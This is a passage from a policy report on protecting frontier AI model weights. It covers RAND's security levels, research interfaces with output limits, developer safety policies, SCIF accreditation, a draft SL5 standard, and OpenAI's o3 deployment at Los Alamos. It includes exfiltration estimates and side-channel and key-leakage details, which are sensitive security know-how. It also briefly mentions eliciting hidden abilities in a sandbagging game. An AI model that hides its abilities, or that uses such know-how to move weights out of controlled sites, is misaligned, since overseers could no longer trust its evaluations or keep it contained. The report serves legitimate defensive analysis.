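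Higher security levels also need more people. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger. For SL4 it is about 100 people, at least ten of whom have direct experience with capable state hackers. A small research laboratory could hardly recruit such a team for one model, so it would probably have to rely on a larger agency.

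### How researchers would work at SL3

At SL3 even authorised users may not read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can usually copy it. This affects research a government laboratory would want to do. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) breaks this rule by giving users full access to the weights. RAND suggests three other ways for researchers to work.

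One option is to restrict the interface to functions that the security team has checked. Ordinary use needs only text input and output. For fine-tuning, the interface could accept and return activations and gradients without revealing the weights. It could not let researchers choose any loss function they like, because RAND warns that an engineer could easily use this freedom to extract the weights. This restriction would rule out some white-box training methods.

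Researchers could also run any code they want on a secure server that limits how much data they can take out. In RAND's example, each of up to 50 approved users may take out 1 gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to remove the 500-gigabyte compressed version of the example model. Fifty users working together, or one intruder in control of all 50 accounts, would need ten months.

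Even this may be too optimistic, because a thief might need only part of the model or find a better way to compress it. RAND therefore recommends setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. The example model would then count as 100 gigabytes, which the 50 accounts could remove in two months. RAND also suggests a total limit of 1% of the weights' size a year, or 10 gigabytes for this model. The 50 monthly allowances add up to 600 gigabytes a year, so a laboratory using this method would need to enforce the total limit as well as the individual allowances.

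The third option is an isolated room with air-gapped computers. Researchers can run any code and read any output there, but guards stop anyone from carrying electronic devices in or out. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible research, though expensive and hard to expand. It is also the closest to what a government can offer, since agencies already have such rooms.

RAND also suggests that no more than 100 people be allowed to run their own code under an output limit, 50 to enter the isolated room, and 20 to copy the weights. A government research group of ordinary size would fit within the first two limits if the developer's own staff did not count towards them.

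### Copies on another organisation's premises

RAND wrote its recommendations for AI companies, but one of the five settings it considered was on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently. Several of RAND's rules would make this difficult. At SL3, no third-party service has access to the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve every complete copy. Each copy must stay within the developer's access-control system. At SL4, third parties may never have access to the weights or to the protected equipment around them.

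The SL4 rule, read literally, excludes a government-held copy because the government is a third party. But RAND probably did not have a national laboratory in mind, and it left government measures outside the scope of its report. A developer could reasonably treat a government site as part of its own protected system if the developer's staff controlled the keys and interfaces there. A copy that government administrators could read would be harder to reconcile with the rule.

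For SL5, RAND expects on-premises deployments to use a new version of the hardware security module. Existing modules are sealed devices that store secret keys and calculate with them without releasing them. The new version would hold an entire model in a tamper-proof case from which no individual or group could extract the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device and listed many unsolved problems, including how several devices could share one large model.

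Such a module would suit a government that wanted to use a frontier model, but would be much less useful for studying one. RAND's version only runs the model and performs limited fine-tuning. Researchers could test the model's behaviour and perhaps bring out hidden abilities with worked examples, but they could not read or alter its activations. RAND expects research that needs direct access to the weights to take place on the completely isolated network instead. A developer that followed the SL5 benchmark strictly could therefore give the government a sealed model to use while keeping most white-box research at its own site.

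Such a network would also slow down research. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves it, and RAND expects such transfers to be rare. The system's owners are not allowed to relax the rules to fix a fault, for example by connecting an outside device to diagnose it.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They differed over details of SL3, with some wanting slightly more and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, including the most capable states, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation.

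If the first group is right, a government could build an adequate facility with methods companies already understand. If the second is right, even the most expensive facility would not stop a leading state that had made the model a top priority, and the only protection would be to have fewer copies. RAND took a position between the two, so it cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

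This disagreement is hard to settle with evidence. The experts agreed more about ordinary hacking than about physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence, where states have the greatest advantage and the people who know most about their secret methods are usually not free to describe them. RAND also found that its experts agreed more on which measures belonged in each level than on which ones contributed most to security. A facility that had to omit some measures therefore could not easily tell how much protection it had lost.

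Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell drastically, for example to the low tens. Others said this was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks that better interfaces would ease the conflict, because a researcher who cannot copy the weights is less of a risk. This is a reason for a government laboratory to control what each researcher can do before cutting the number of researchers.

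Output limits also caused what RAND calls a "heated debate". Supporters considered them extremely useful and thought they would do little harm to legitimate work, while critics said they were ineffective and would harm it severely. A limit that would make a service with millions of customers unworkable might hardly affect a few dozen researchers who need to take out only graphs and conclusions. A research facility is therefore one of the easier places to apply output limits, provided it has enough computing power for researchers to do all their analysis on site.

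The experts did agree that insiders were a significant risk, and they strongly supported confidential computing. But RAND described the technology in 2024 as not yet ready for regular use and noted that the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks, which is a serious weakness when somebody else owns the building.

### How close anyone has come to SL5

In 2024 RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It saw no feasible way to use standard products and methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Several of the measures it listed did not yet exist, even though it had left out any that needed entirely new research.

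Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, held the same view a year later. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) he wrote that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against top-priority operations by the most capable states. He thought that if US national security suddenly depended on such protection, the country would still be years away from having it. This judgement covers government buildings as well as company data centres. It does not rule out a smaller facility used only to study a model, because "full use" includes running the model for large numbers of people.

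Nevo proposed that the US government first study whether it could convert existing sites, then build pilot facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these could also securely house a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. A research facility for a few dozen people would be closer to Nevo's pilots than to these data centres in size, and presumably in cost.

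Developers were much further from SL5. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies had just finished SL2 or were becoming solid at SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and some were much lower. She based this on her impression from working with the companies, not on an audit, and said none of it was public. She also said some researchers still had weights on their laptops, which RAND's benchmark forbids even at SL2.

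Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. It aims to give US developers the option of using SL5 within three years. Thiergart thought the effort had started about three years too late. One of its open questions was whether a model protected at SL5 could serve users at all. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft SL5 standard, which makes the goal more concrete but does not show that anyone has built such a system.

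Thiergart explained why companies cannot simply copy the methods of intelligence agencies. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and government clearances take too long for a fast-moving industry. Dividing knowledge into separate compartments, as secret programmes do, would slow the work too much. Few leading engineers would move to a remote site beside a data centre. These obstacles are smaller for a government laboratory with a fixed research programme and staff who already have clearances. The obstacles would return if the laboratory depended on the developer's engineers to install and repair the model.

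Thiergart's estimate suggests that a government facility at SL3 would have been about as secure as many developers were in 2025. This comparison helps judge whether a developer's demands are reasonable, though a second site would add risk even if it were equally secure.

### What developers require of themselves

Several developers have published policies that link a model's abilities to the precautions they promise to take. Anthropic introduced the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later comparison by the model-testing research organisation METR, counted twelve. These policies are the best public evidence of how much security developers think their weights need, but they set targets and do not show whether the companies have met them.

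Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a series of conditional promises. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would introduce stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. The company calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it put the third, ASL-3, into effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had prepared the safeguards because it expected its next models might need them.

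ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but it appears to cover fewer insiders. According to the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026), an amendment of 14 May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. RAND's SL3 should stop threats from insiders as senior as a leading member of the research team. A government host would worry most about an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, and Anthropic did not promise that ASL-3 would protect against theft by such an employee at its own offices.

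In October 2024, Anthropic described its planned security measures but stressed that the description was not binding. Researchers would get tools that did not give them direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed direct access would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval, and the permission would be temporary. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to search its premises for listening devices. Many of these measures resemble those in RAND's SL3, and a developer could reasonably expect a government laboratory to adopt them too.

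Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes both roadmaps with detailed safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power to request an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. Such a review could expose weak reasoning about security, but an attempt by skilled outsiders to steal the weights would be more convincing. Anthropic's 2024 plan also included such an attempt, though the company itself would commission it.

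Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 version also raised the recommended security for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This improves on the earlier SL2 target, which Nevo had criticised because it applied even to models that could substantially help somebody cause mass casualties, but it is still not designed to stop state intelligence agencies.

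Google may also go ahead without reaching the recommended level if it judges its security adequate for another reason, such as that its protection matches or exceeds that of other models with similar abilities. Extra security at Google does less to protect the public if a thief can steal an equally capable model elsewhere, and Google argues that some precautions work only if the whole industry adopts them. But companies could also use one another's weak security to excuse their own. The comparison with other models can't justify weaker security for a model that is clearly ahead of its rivals, which is the one a foreign state would most want.

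Nevo considered the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, vaguer about security. He objected that it committed the company to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He blamed the market more than any one company, because a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they do not.

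Outsiders cannot check much of this. Google tests its security infrastructure with simulated attacks and other assessments, but the commentary on its framework finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Secrecy is partly justified because a detailed public audit would help attackers, which is the reason Anthropic gives for describing its measures only in general terms. A government with cleared inspectors could examine a developer's security without publishing the details. The developer could ask to examine the government's security in return before handing over a copy of the weights.

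These policies are promises about the developer's own conduct, so they do not by themselves bind a government laboratory that receives the weights. They may still restrict whether the developer can send the weights. Google's framework applies its security condition to the model weights rather than to a particular building, so a poorly protected copy elsewhere would arguably violate that condition unless Google judged the protection adequate. RAND's SL3 similarly requires any supplier with possible access to sensitive material to match the developer's security. The laboratory would have to meet such a standard only if a contract or law required it.

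## Do cleared government facilities reach that level?

An accredited US government site for Top Secret intelligence meets one of RAND's SL5 requirements in full and several others in part. Accreditation covers the building, its doors and alarms, and its shielding against leaked emissions. Officials vet the staff and approve the computers separately. These approvals barely address AI chips, machine-learning software or the amount of data an authorised user can take out, so a site certified to hold secrets is not automatically certified at SL5. A research laboratory would need little computing power compared with existing classified machines, but it would have more trouble finding cleared researchers.

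### What accreditation covers

US intelligence agencies share one set of rules for SCIFs, based on Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). The directive lets staff handle or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in an accredited SCIF. The head of each agency accredits its SCIFs or appoints an official to do so. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it would probably need an intelligence agency to sponsor its site. A developer's weights are a trade secret, and Directive 705 would not require anyone to keep them in a SCIF unless the government classified them as SCI.

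The accrediting official works from a more detailed text, the Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). The official must approve the design and a construction security plan before work starts. Inside the United States, US companies must build the SCIF using US citizens or permanent residents, and the official must arrange extra precautions for any non-citizens. The walls, floor and ceiling must resist forced and secret entry and show visible traces of any break-in. Staff enter through an access control, such as a badge reader with a PIN, and an alarm detects intruders. Nobody may bring in a radio transmitter unless a specialist has judged the risk low and the official has agreed.

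The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) recommends walls made of three layers of plasterboard, each about 16 millimetres thick, over studs and sound insulation. Builders add steel mesh or plywood if staff will leave secret material outside safes and the site has no outer layer of protection, such as a guarded compound or a controlled building around it. These walls can slow an intruder and show signs of a break-in, but the site also depends on guards who answer the alarm within 5 or 15 minutes. RAND recommends considerably more guarding than this for SL5.

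Whether a site could hold weights depends partly on how it stores secret material. Under closed storage, staff lock all secret material in approved containers when they leave. This works for paper, but a rack of AI servers that runs overnight and needs heavy cooling can't be locked in an ordinary safe. The laboratory would need staff on duty day and night, or the equivalent of open storage, which allows material to stay outside containers when the room is empty. Open storage requires its own accreditation, so a secure meeting room accredited only for closed storage might need new walls before it could house the servers.

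An agency could also put the laboratory in a compartmented area, which is a room or group of rooms inside an existing SCIF reserved for people with an additional permission. This would keep other cleared staff away from the model. The laboratory would still depend on the SCIF's alarm, because the National Counterintelligence and Security Center forbids separate alarm systems in compartmented areas.

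Two accredited sites may offer different protection. An accrediting official can accept an unusual measure that protects at least as well as the standard one, and the head of an agency can waive a requirement if a mission requires it. SCIFs already in use in 2010 could follow the older rules until their next accreditation. The Intelligence Community's *ICS 705-2* also lets some sites that lost accreditation regain it once under their original standards. Intelligence agencies must accept one another's SCIFs if these have no waivers, but a developer has no such duty and could reasonably ask which rules a site followed and what exceptions it received.

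The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers may be wrong when they claim that their containers or modular buildings need no changes before accreditation. If a developer delivered its servers in a sealed container, the accrediting official would still have to inspect it.

### Shielding against leaked emissions

Working computers give off faint radio, electrical and acoustic signals. An eavesdropper can sometimes use these signals to work out what the computers are processing. The US government uses the name TEMPEST for both this problem and the defences against it. The defences include metal foil in the walls, filters on power lines and a ban on wireless equipment.

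Accreditation does not guarantee that a site has all of these measures. A certified TEMPEST specialist reviews the building plans and decides which ones the site needs. The Intelligence Community advises builders to install any radio shielding during construction, because adding it later costs much more. An agency converting an office SCIF into an AI laboratory would therefore want a new TEMPEST review before buying the servers.

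RAND reports that many experts think nobody could steal a complete set of weights through stray emissions, because the file is too large and the signals carry too little data. An attacker could instead steal the key that decrypts the weights. A common type of encryption key is 32 bytes long, so a channel that would take centuries to leak a terabyte might leak the key in minutes. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted file to use the key.

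RAND asks for protection against the simplest of these attacks at SL4. At SL5 it adds measures inside the machine, such as random noise and deliberate delays. A shielded room does not stop one program from learning another's secrets by timing a calculation on a chip they share.

### Vetting and approval of the computers

An accredited building still needs cleared people and approved computers. Applicants for a US clearance fill in the SF-86, a long form about their past, and government investigators check the answers. Agencies that handle classified information must also run an insider threat programme. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce a catalogue of controls from NIST, the US standards institute, which explains that these programmes monitor individual employees' activity on government-owned classified computers. The programmes also use personnel records, because disgruntled behaviour and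 conflicts with colleagues sometimes precede an insider crime.

The intelligence agencies follow a separate rule for computers, Directive 503, under which a senior official weighs a system's remaining risks and authorises it to operate. Most of the security controls come from the NIST catalogue, and a further set of instructions covers national security systems. The Defense Department has its own approval, Impact Level 6, for cloud systems that hold information up to Secret. Impact Level 6 incorporates FedRAMP High, the strict civilian cloud standard that RAND requires at SL4.

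These approvals cover encryption, passwords, logs and software updates, but some rules apply only where the equipment supports them. Thiergart and colleagues note that the national security instructions require a check of the start-up software on all components that can perform one. If an AI chip can't perform this check, the computer around it might pass while the chip, which holds the unencrypted weights, remains unchecked.

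### Comparison with SL4 and SL5

RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5 have dozens of entries. The table shows how far an accredited American site meets the entries that matter most for a research laboratory.

| RAND's requirement | Level | Position at an accredited site |
|---|---|---|
| Protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI | SL5 | Met, if the site and its staff have approval for that material |
| No unauthorised devices near the weights | SL4 | Largely met; portable devices need approval |
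| Advanced programme against insider threats | SL4 | Partly met; agencies must have a programme, but its quality varies |
| Guards and a log of all access | SL4, stricter at SL5 | Partly met; alarms and entry control are standard, but guarding depends on the site |
| Protection against leaked emissions | SL4, stricter at SL5 | Partly met; a specialist decides on the shielding |
| FedRAMP High | SL4 | Met, if the computers have Impact Level 6 approval |
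| Regular attempts to steal the weights | SL4 | Partly met; many classified networks test for leaks, but not for the theft of a model |
| Supervision of everyone with access | SL5 | Not a general rule in SCIFs |
| Limits on output, set in hardware | SL4 | Not part of accreditation |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Not part of accreditation |
| Source-code audit of all hardware | SL4 | Not part of the building's accreditation |
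| Equal response times, so that timing reveals nothing | SL5 | Not part of accreditation |
| Independent layers of defence | Four at SL4, eight at SL5 | Accreditation has no such count |

The site is strongest against outsiders who try to enter or listen in, and weakest against people already allowed to use the computer. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so stronger walls and more guards could not compensate for the lack of a limit on output.

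Soundproof walls and a ban on phones would protect a developer's know-how more than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a person can reveal some AI design methods in a brief conversation, or by letting someone see a screen.

### Where a government site is ahead

A company can set up guards, alarms and soundproof rooms, but it cannot investigate its staff as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues say private vetting is inherently limited because a company may use only sources that are lawfully open to it. They also doubt whether employers could monitor staff closely enough in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. They suggest that developers may need a classified contract, an arrangement to share information with the government, or a new law. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists wider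 access to government vetting as one way the state could help developers without regulating them.

Government agencies also know more about foreign spies. They already employ people who have dealt with them and can find unknown software flaws, as RAND wants at SL4. Nevo proposed that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using real unknown flaws, break-ins and the passwords of simulated insiders. If a laboratory withstood several of these attacks, a developer would have much better evidence that the laboratory was secure than an accreditation certificate provides.

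Another advantage of classified networks is that many automatically test whether they can reach the internet. But one expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. RAND also cites a study by the security company ESET that found 17 sets of malware designed to cross air gaps on USB devices, all probably the work of states. Many had operated for years before anyone detected them. A government air gap is a serious obstacle, but a developer should not assume that it always keeps a network isolated.

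### Where accreditation is little evidence

Researchers run models on software that changes quickly and draws on code from many outside programmers. RAND considers the most popular packages, including PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA, too flexible or too dependent on other code to be reliably secure. In December 2022, attackers replaced one component of a test version of PyTorch and extracted sensitive data from computers that installed it. In 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in graphics chips that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, possibly including weights. An air gap makes it harder for stolen data to leave, but the laboratory would still have to bring in new software regularly, and any of it could be harmful.

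Limits on bulk output are missing for a different reason, which is that they would make little sense for documents, where a single page may contain the whole secret. In compartmented areas used for viewing or discussing secrets, staff may need approval to move data to a portable drive. These rules control who may transfer what, but they do not set a yearly total in proportion to the size of a model.

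*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy group, found similar gaps in the standards that companies and civilian agencies commonly use. It compared those standards with the needs of a single-owner data centre used to train frontier models. It concluded that the standards worked well for the settings they were written for, but that nobody had designed them for AI training.

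The Foundation names six gaps. Most of the traffic in a training cluster passes between chips, so ordinary inspection equipment at the entrance misses it. The systems that manage the cluster can reach many machines at once, so an attacker who controls them can spread quickly. AI hardware comes from few suppliers, so buyers have little power to demand better security. Checkpoints, which a training program saves so that it can resume after a failure, need more protection because each is also a portable copy of the model. Monitoring tools may be too slow for the traffic, and operators may hesitate to stop an expensive training run during an attack. Finally, ordinary data centre standards rarely require enough protection against emissions.

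A government research laboratory would have some of these problems on a smaller scale. It would use far fewer chips than a training centre, so it could monitor them more easily, and it could stop an experiment with little loss. It would already have access to TEMPEST specialists. But it would buy the same chips and management systems from the same suppliers, and every fine-tuning experiment could leave checkpoints behind. The Foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage and the network that manages the machines as highly sensitive systems. Neither step needs new technology, so an agency could take both before the weights arrived.

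As a longer-term remedy, the Foundation suggests adding AI-specific requirements to an established standard such as the NIST catalogue. A group of security specialists published a first attempt at this a month later.

### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 standard in March 2026. It adds guidance to 43 controls in ten families of the NIST catalogue, from access control to the supply of parts. It concentrates on work that takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and omits many ordinary controls that an SL5 site would also need. The aim is that developers could have SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029, and could switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, writes on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, without a special effort, AI will likely be able to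 automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

The draft takes its building rules from Directive 705 and tightens some of them. All equipment networked to the protected models must be in a "Red Zone", which has continuous walls, no windows unless safety rules require them, and protection against emissions. Every entrance needs a pair of interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. The draft requires hardened and alarmed conduits for all traffic that leaves a Red Zone from the machines with the weights, whereas ordinary SCIF rules require them only for cables that carry unencrypted secrets. Those machines also need shielded racks that weaken emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The draft leaves open whether every rack needs this much shielding.

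The owner's main security concerns determine how many of the building rules apply. An owner worried only about the theft of weights and keys could use a smaller set of rules than one who also wanted to prevent sabotage or the theft of research methods. A government laboratory would probably need the fuller set, because its discussions could reveal both a developer's methods and secret test questions.

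Inside the Red Zone, two authorised people must be present at all times. Only people in the highest of five personnel tiers may enter without an escort, and they must accompany everyone else continuously. The tiers are the draft's private substitute for security clearances:

- Tiers 1 and 2 cover ordinary company access. Staff sign a confidentiality agreement and accept some monitoring.
- Tier 3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs.
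- Tier 4 adds notice of travel and acceptance that sensitive actions need two people. Vetting includes interviews with the employee and with referees.
- Tier 5 is for custodians of the weights. They have the closest monitoring, special handling rules and restrictions after they leave the job.

Everyone completes a private version of the SF-86. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but do not claim it is strong enough to stop the most capable states.

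They are also unsure whether a company that certifies its own building gives as much assurance as government accreditation. US agencies accredit their own SCIFs too, so a government site is not necessarily judged by an outsider. But government rules divide the responsibilities. The site security manager oversees construction and reports to the accrediting official, and the Intelligence Community does not allow the person who accredits SCIFs to also grant waivers. Agencies must report every waiver centrally. A company could divide responsibilities the same way, though its security chief would still work for managers who want the site to open on time.

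A government laboratory that followed the draft could avoid both weaknesses by using real clearances and an accrediting official from another agency. It would still have to build the technical protections, some of which depend on chips that manufacturers do not yet sell.

### How much computing a laboratory needs

An Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 1-terabyte example model needs eight of them. A standard server has eight, which would leave 128 gigabytes for the text and activations. One server could therefore run the model for a few researchers at a time, though a larger team would need several.

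Fine-tuning all the weights takes much more memory, because the training program keeps other numbers for each weight. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that guide the next adjustment. For the example model's trillion weights, this comes to 16 terabytes. At 141 gigabytes per chip, the laboratory would need at least 114 chips, or 15 eight-chip servers, and more to hold activations.

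Researchers can often manage with less by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. This might be enough to bring out a hidden ability with worked examples, as UK AISI did in its sandbagging game. Some experiments would still require full fine-tuning, such as testing whether a safety method survives extensive retraining.

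Real frontier models may be several times larger. A model with five trillion weights, stored the same way, would need 36 chips to run and 568 for full fine-tuning.

Classified computers of this size exist. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that runs classified nuclear weapons simulations, has more than 44,000 processors with 128 gigabytes of memory each. Full fine-tuning of the example model would fill the memory of 125 of them, about 0.3% of the machine. But El Capitan uses AMD chips, so a developer might have to adapt software written for Nvidia chips. Other scientists also use El Capitan, whereas RAND calls for keeping weights on dedicated machines from SL3 upwards.

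A separate installation would be small for a national laboratory but large for an ordinary SCIF. An eight-chip server can draw around 10 kilowatts, so 15 could draw 150 kilowatts before cooling. An office built for analysts at desks is unlikely to have that much power. Builders would also have to run each new pipe and cable through the wall without compromising the secure perimeter. A laboratory limited to running the model and light fine-tuning could fit into many more existing sites than one equipped for full fine-tuning.

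### Who could work there

US agencies normally grant clearances only to citizens, under Executive Order 12968. Exceptions for foreign nationals are narrow and rarely useful for Top Secret work. This excludes the many non-citizens who, as Thiergart mentioned, work on developers' technical staff. Her group's draft does not solve the problem for private sites either, and does not specify which checks would count as equivalent for people from other countries.

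Staff from some allied governments may be able to work in cleared US facilities. In 2021 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center added a chapter on placing officers from the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) in US SCIFs. The placements depend on agreements between the governments. Researchers from UK AISI might be able to work in an American laboratory on these terms if they held suitable British clearances and the developer consented.

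Delay may be as serious an obstacle as citizenship. Top Secret clearances commonly took more than six months in 2024 and 2025. A researcher who applied when a model arrived could lose over half of the first year, when studying the model is most useful. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to choose researchers and get them cleared before it knew which model it would receive, or train people who already have clearances, but interpretability research takes time to learn.

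Developers' engineers would also need clearances or escorts. A site with a new kind of server would probably need their help often in its first months. Under the draft SL5 rules, a custodian would have to accompany each visitor who was not in the highest tier and log what the visitor did.

A government laboratory would probably run out of cleared interpretability researchers before it reached RAND's limit of 50 people for an isolated room. Keeping two authorised people in the room at all hours for security would also take 336 hours of work a week, or nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. The laboratory could avoid most of this work by locking the room at night, provided that the site had open-storage approval and experiments could run unattended.

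The draft standard would slow researchers down as well. It forbids interactive coding on machines with direct access to the weights, so researchers could not type a command, look at the result and immediately try another. Somebody would have to test and sign each new program before it ran. A laboratory with 20 researchers might therefore need several reviewers who understood both security and machine learning and could qualify for clearances.

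## Which frontier models have governments already hosted?

At least one developer has brought the weights of a closed frontier model into a government laboratory. In May 2025 OpenAI delivered its reasoning model o3 to Los Alamos, where scientists from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories use it as a chatbot. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google have also offered models on isolated government networks, usually through a company-run cloud. As far as is publicly known, users of all these systems can only send prompts and receive answers. CAISI and UK AISI get access to unreleased models and versions with weaker safeguards, but neither appears to have announced receiving a closed model's weights from a developer.

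### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory had already worked together on safety tests. In 2024 they planned an experiment to measure how much GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, would help experts carry out and troubleshoot standard biology lab tasks. Los Alamos called it the first laboratory test of a frontier model that could handle images and speech as well as text. Earlier studies had used only written tasks. An experiment like this needs only black-box access to the model.

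The agreement of 30 January 2025 went further because it put a model on the government's own machine. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to install o1, or another model in the same series, on the Venado supercomputer. Scientists at Los Alamos would share the supercomputer with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that it would move Venado to a classified network. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, OpenAI announced the deal at a Washington meeting with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration.

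Los Alamos has enough computing power on Venado to do white-box research, not just run a chatbot. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, says Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with an AI processor (*NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, 2025). Nvidia sells these chips with 96 or 144 gigabytes of fast memory. Even with 96 gigabytes each, 11 chips could hold the 1-terabyte example model, and 167 chips, about 6.5% of the machine, could hold everything needed to fine-tune all its weights.

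An OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Joshua Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026 for the article. If o3 is anywhere near the size of the example model, the weights would have fit on a few portable drives. Hand delivery kept the file off the internet and the guards protected it on the way, but neither precaution protects it once it is on the machine.

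Accounts differ on when Venado joined the classified network. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 8 May 2025) describes the move as under way. Vox dates it to August and says scientists used the system for a wide range of research before then. The laboratory's date is probably more reliable, and Vox may have mistaken the public launch for the move. If Vox is right, the weights could have spent up to three months on a less protected network.

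Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado. It said scientists would use the machine to study the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats, among other subjects. Its director, Thom Mason, said nobody had used OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on such a government computer before.

Users reach o3 from their desktop computers and type questions much as they would on OpenAI's public website, according to Vox. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Keating he was surprised at how quickly people came to depend on the model. Nobody in the article mentions examining the model's activations or altering its weights. The move to the classified network cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado.

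### What OpenAI and Los Alamos have not disclosed

OpenAI, the laboratory and the NNSA did not answer the main security questions in their announcements: who holds the keys to the weights, whether the laboratory's administrators can read or copy them, how much data a user can take out, and what happens to the weights when the agreement ends.

It is unclear whether Los Alamos has a government-held copy or a developer-run enclave. The government owns the site, and a contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the NNSA. If Triad's staff administer Venado in the usual way, they could probably read the weights from its memory while the model is running, even if OpenAI holds the keys to the stored file. OpenAI could have used confidential computing to try to prevent this, but has not said that it did.

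OpenAI has said little more about its own staff. For nuclear security work, it promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. This gives the company some say over what the laboratories use the model for. We cannot tell from this whether OpenAI employees work at the site, can see what users ask, or can switch the model off. Venado has no internet connection, so OpenAI cannot supervise the model there remotely the way it supervises its public service.

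Some of this may be secret for good reason. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, drew attention to the briefcases, and one reader replied that most of the relevant information was probably classified. OpenAI may have much stronger protections at Los Alamos than it has described, but an outsider cannot assume so, and another developer could not use the case as a precedent without seeing the details.

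Neither organisation appears to have announced a newer OpenAI model for Venado. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the August 2025 launch, so o3 was no longer the company's best model by then. A year later, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to government workers through ChatGPT Enterprise, a cloud service approved for federal use (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). A cloud service is much easier to update than a machine that needs a new delivery of weights each time. A laboratory that wanted to study the newest models on an isolated network would have to arrange such deliveries several times a year.

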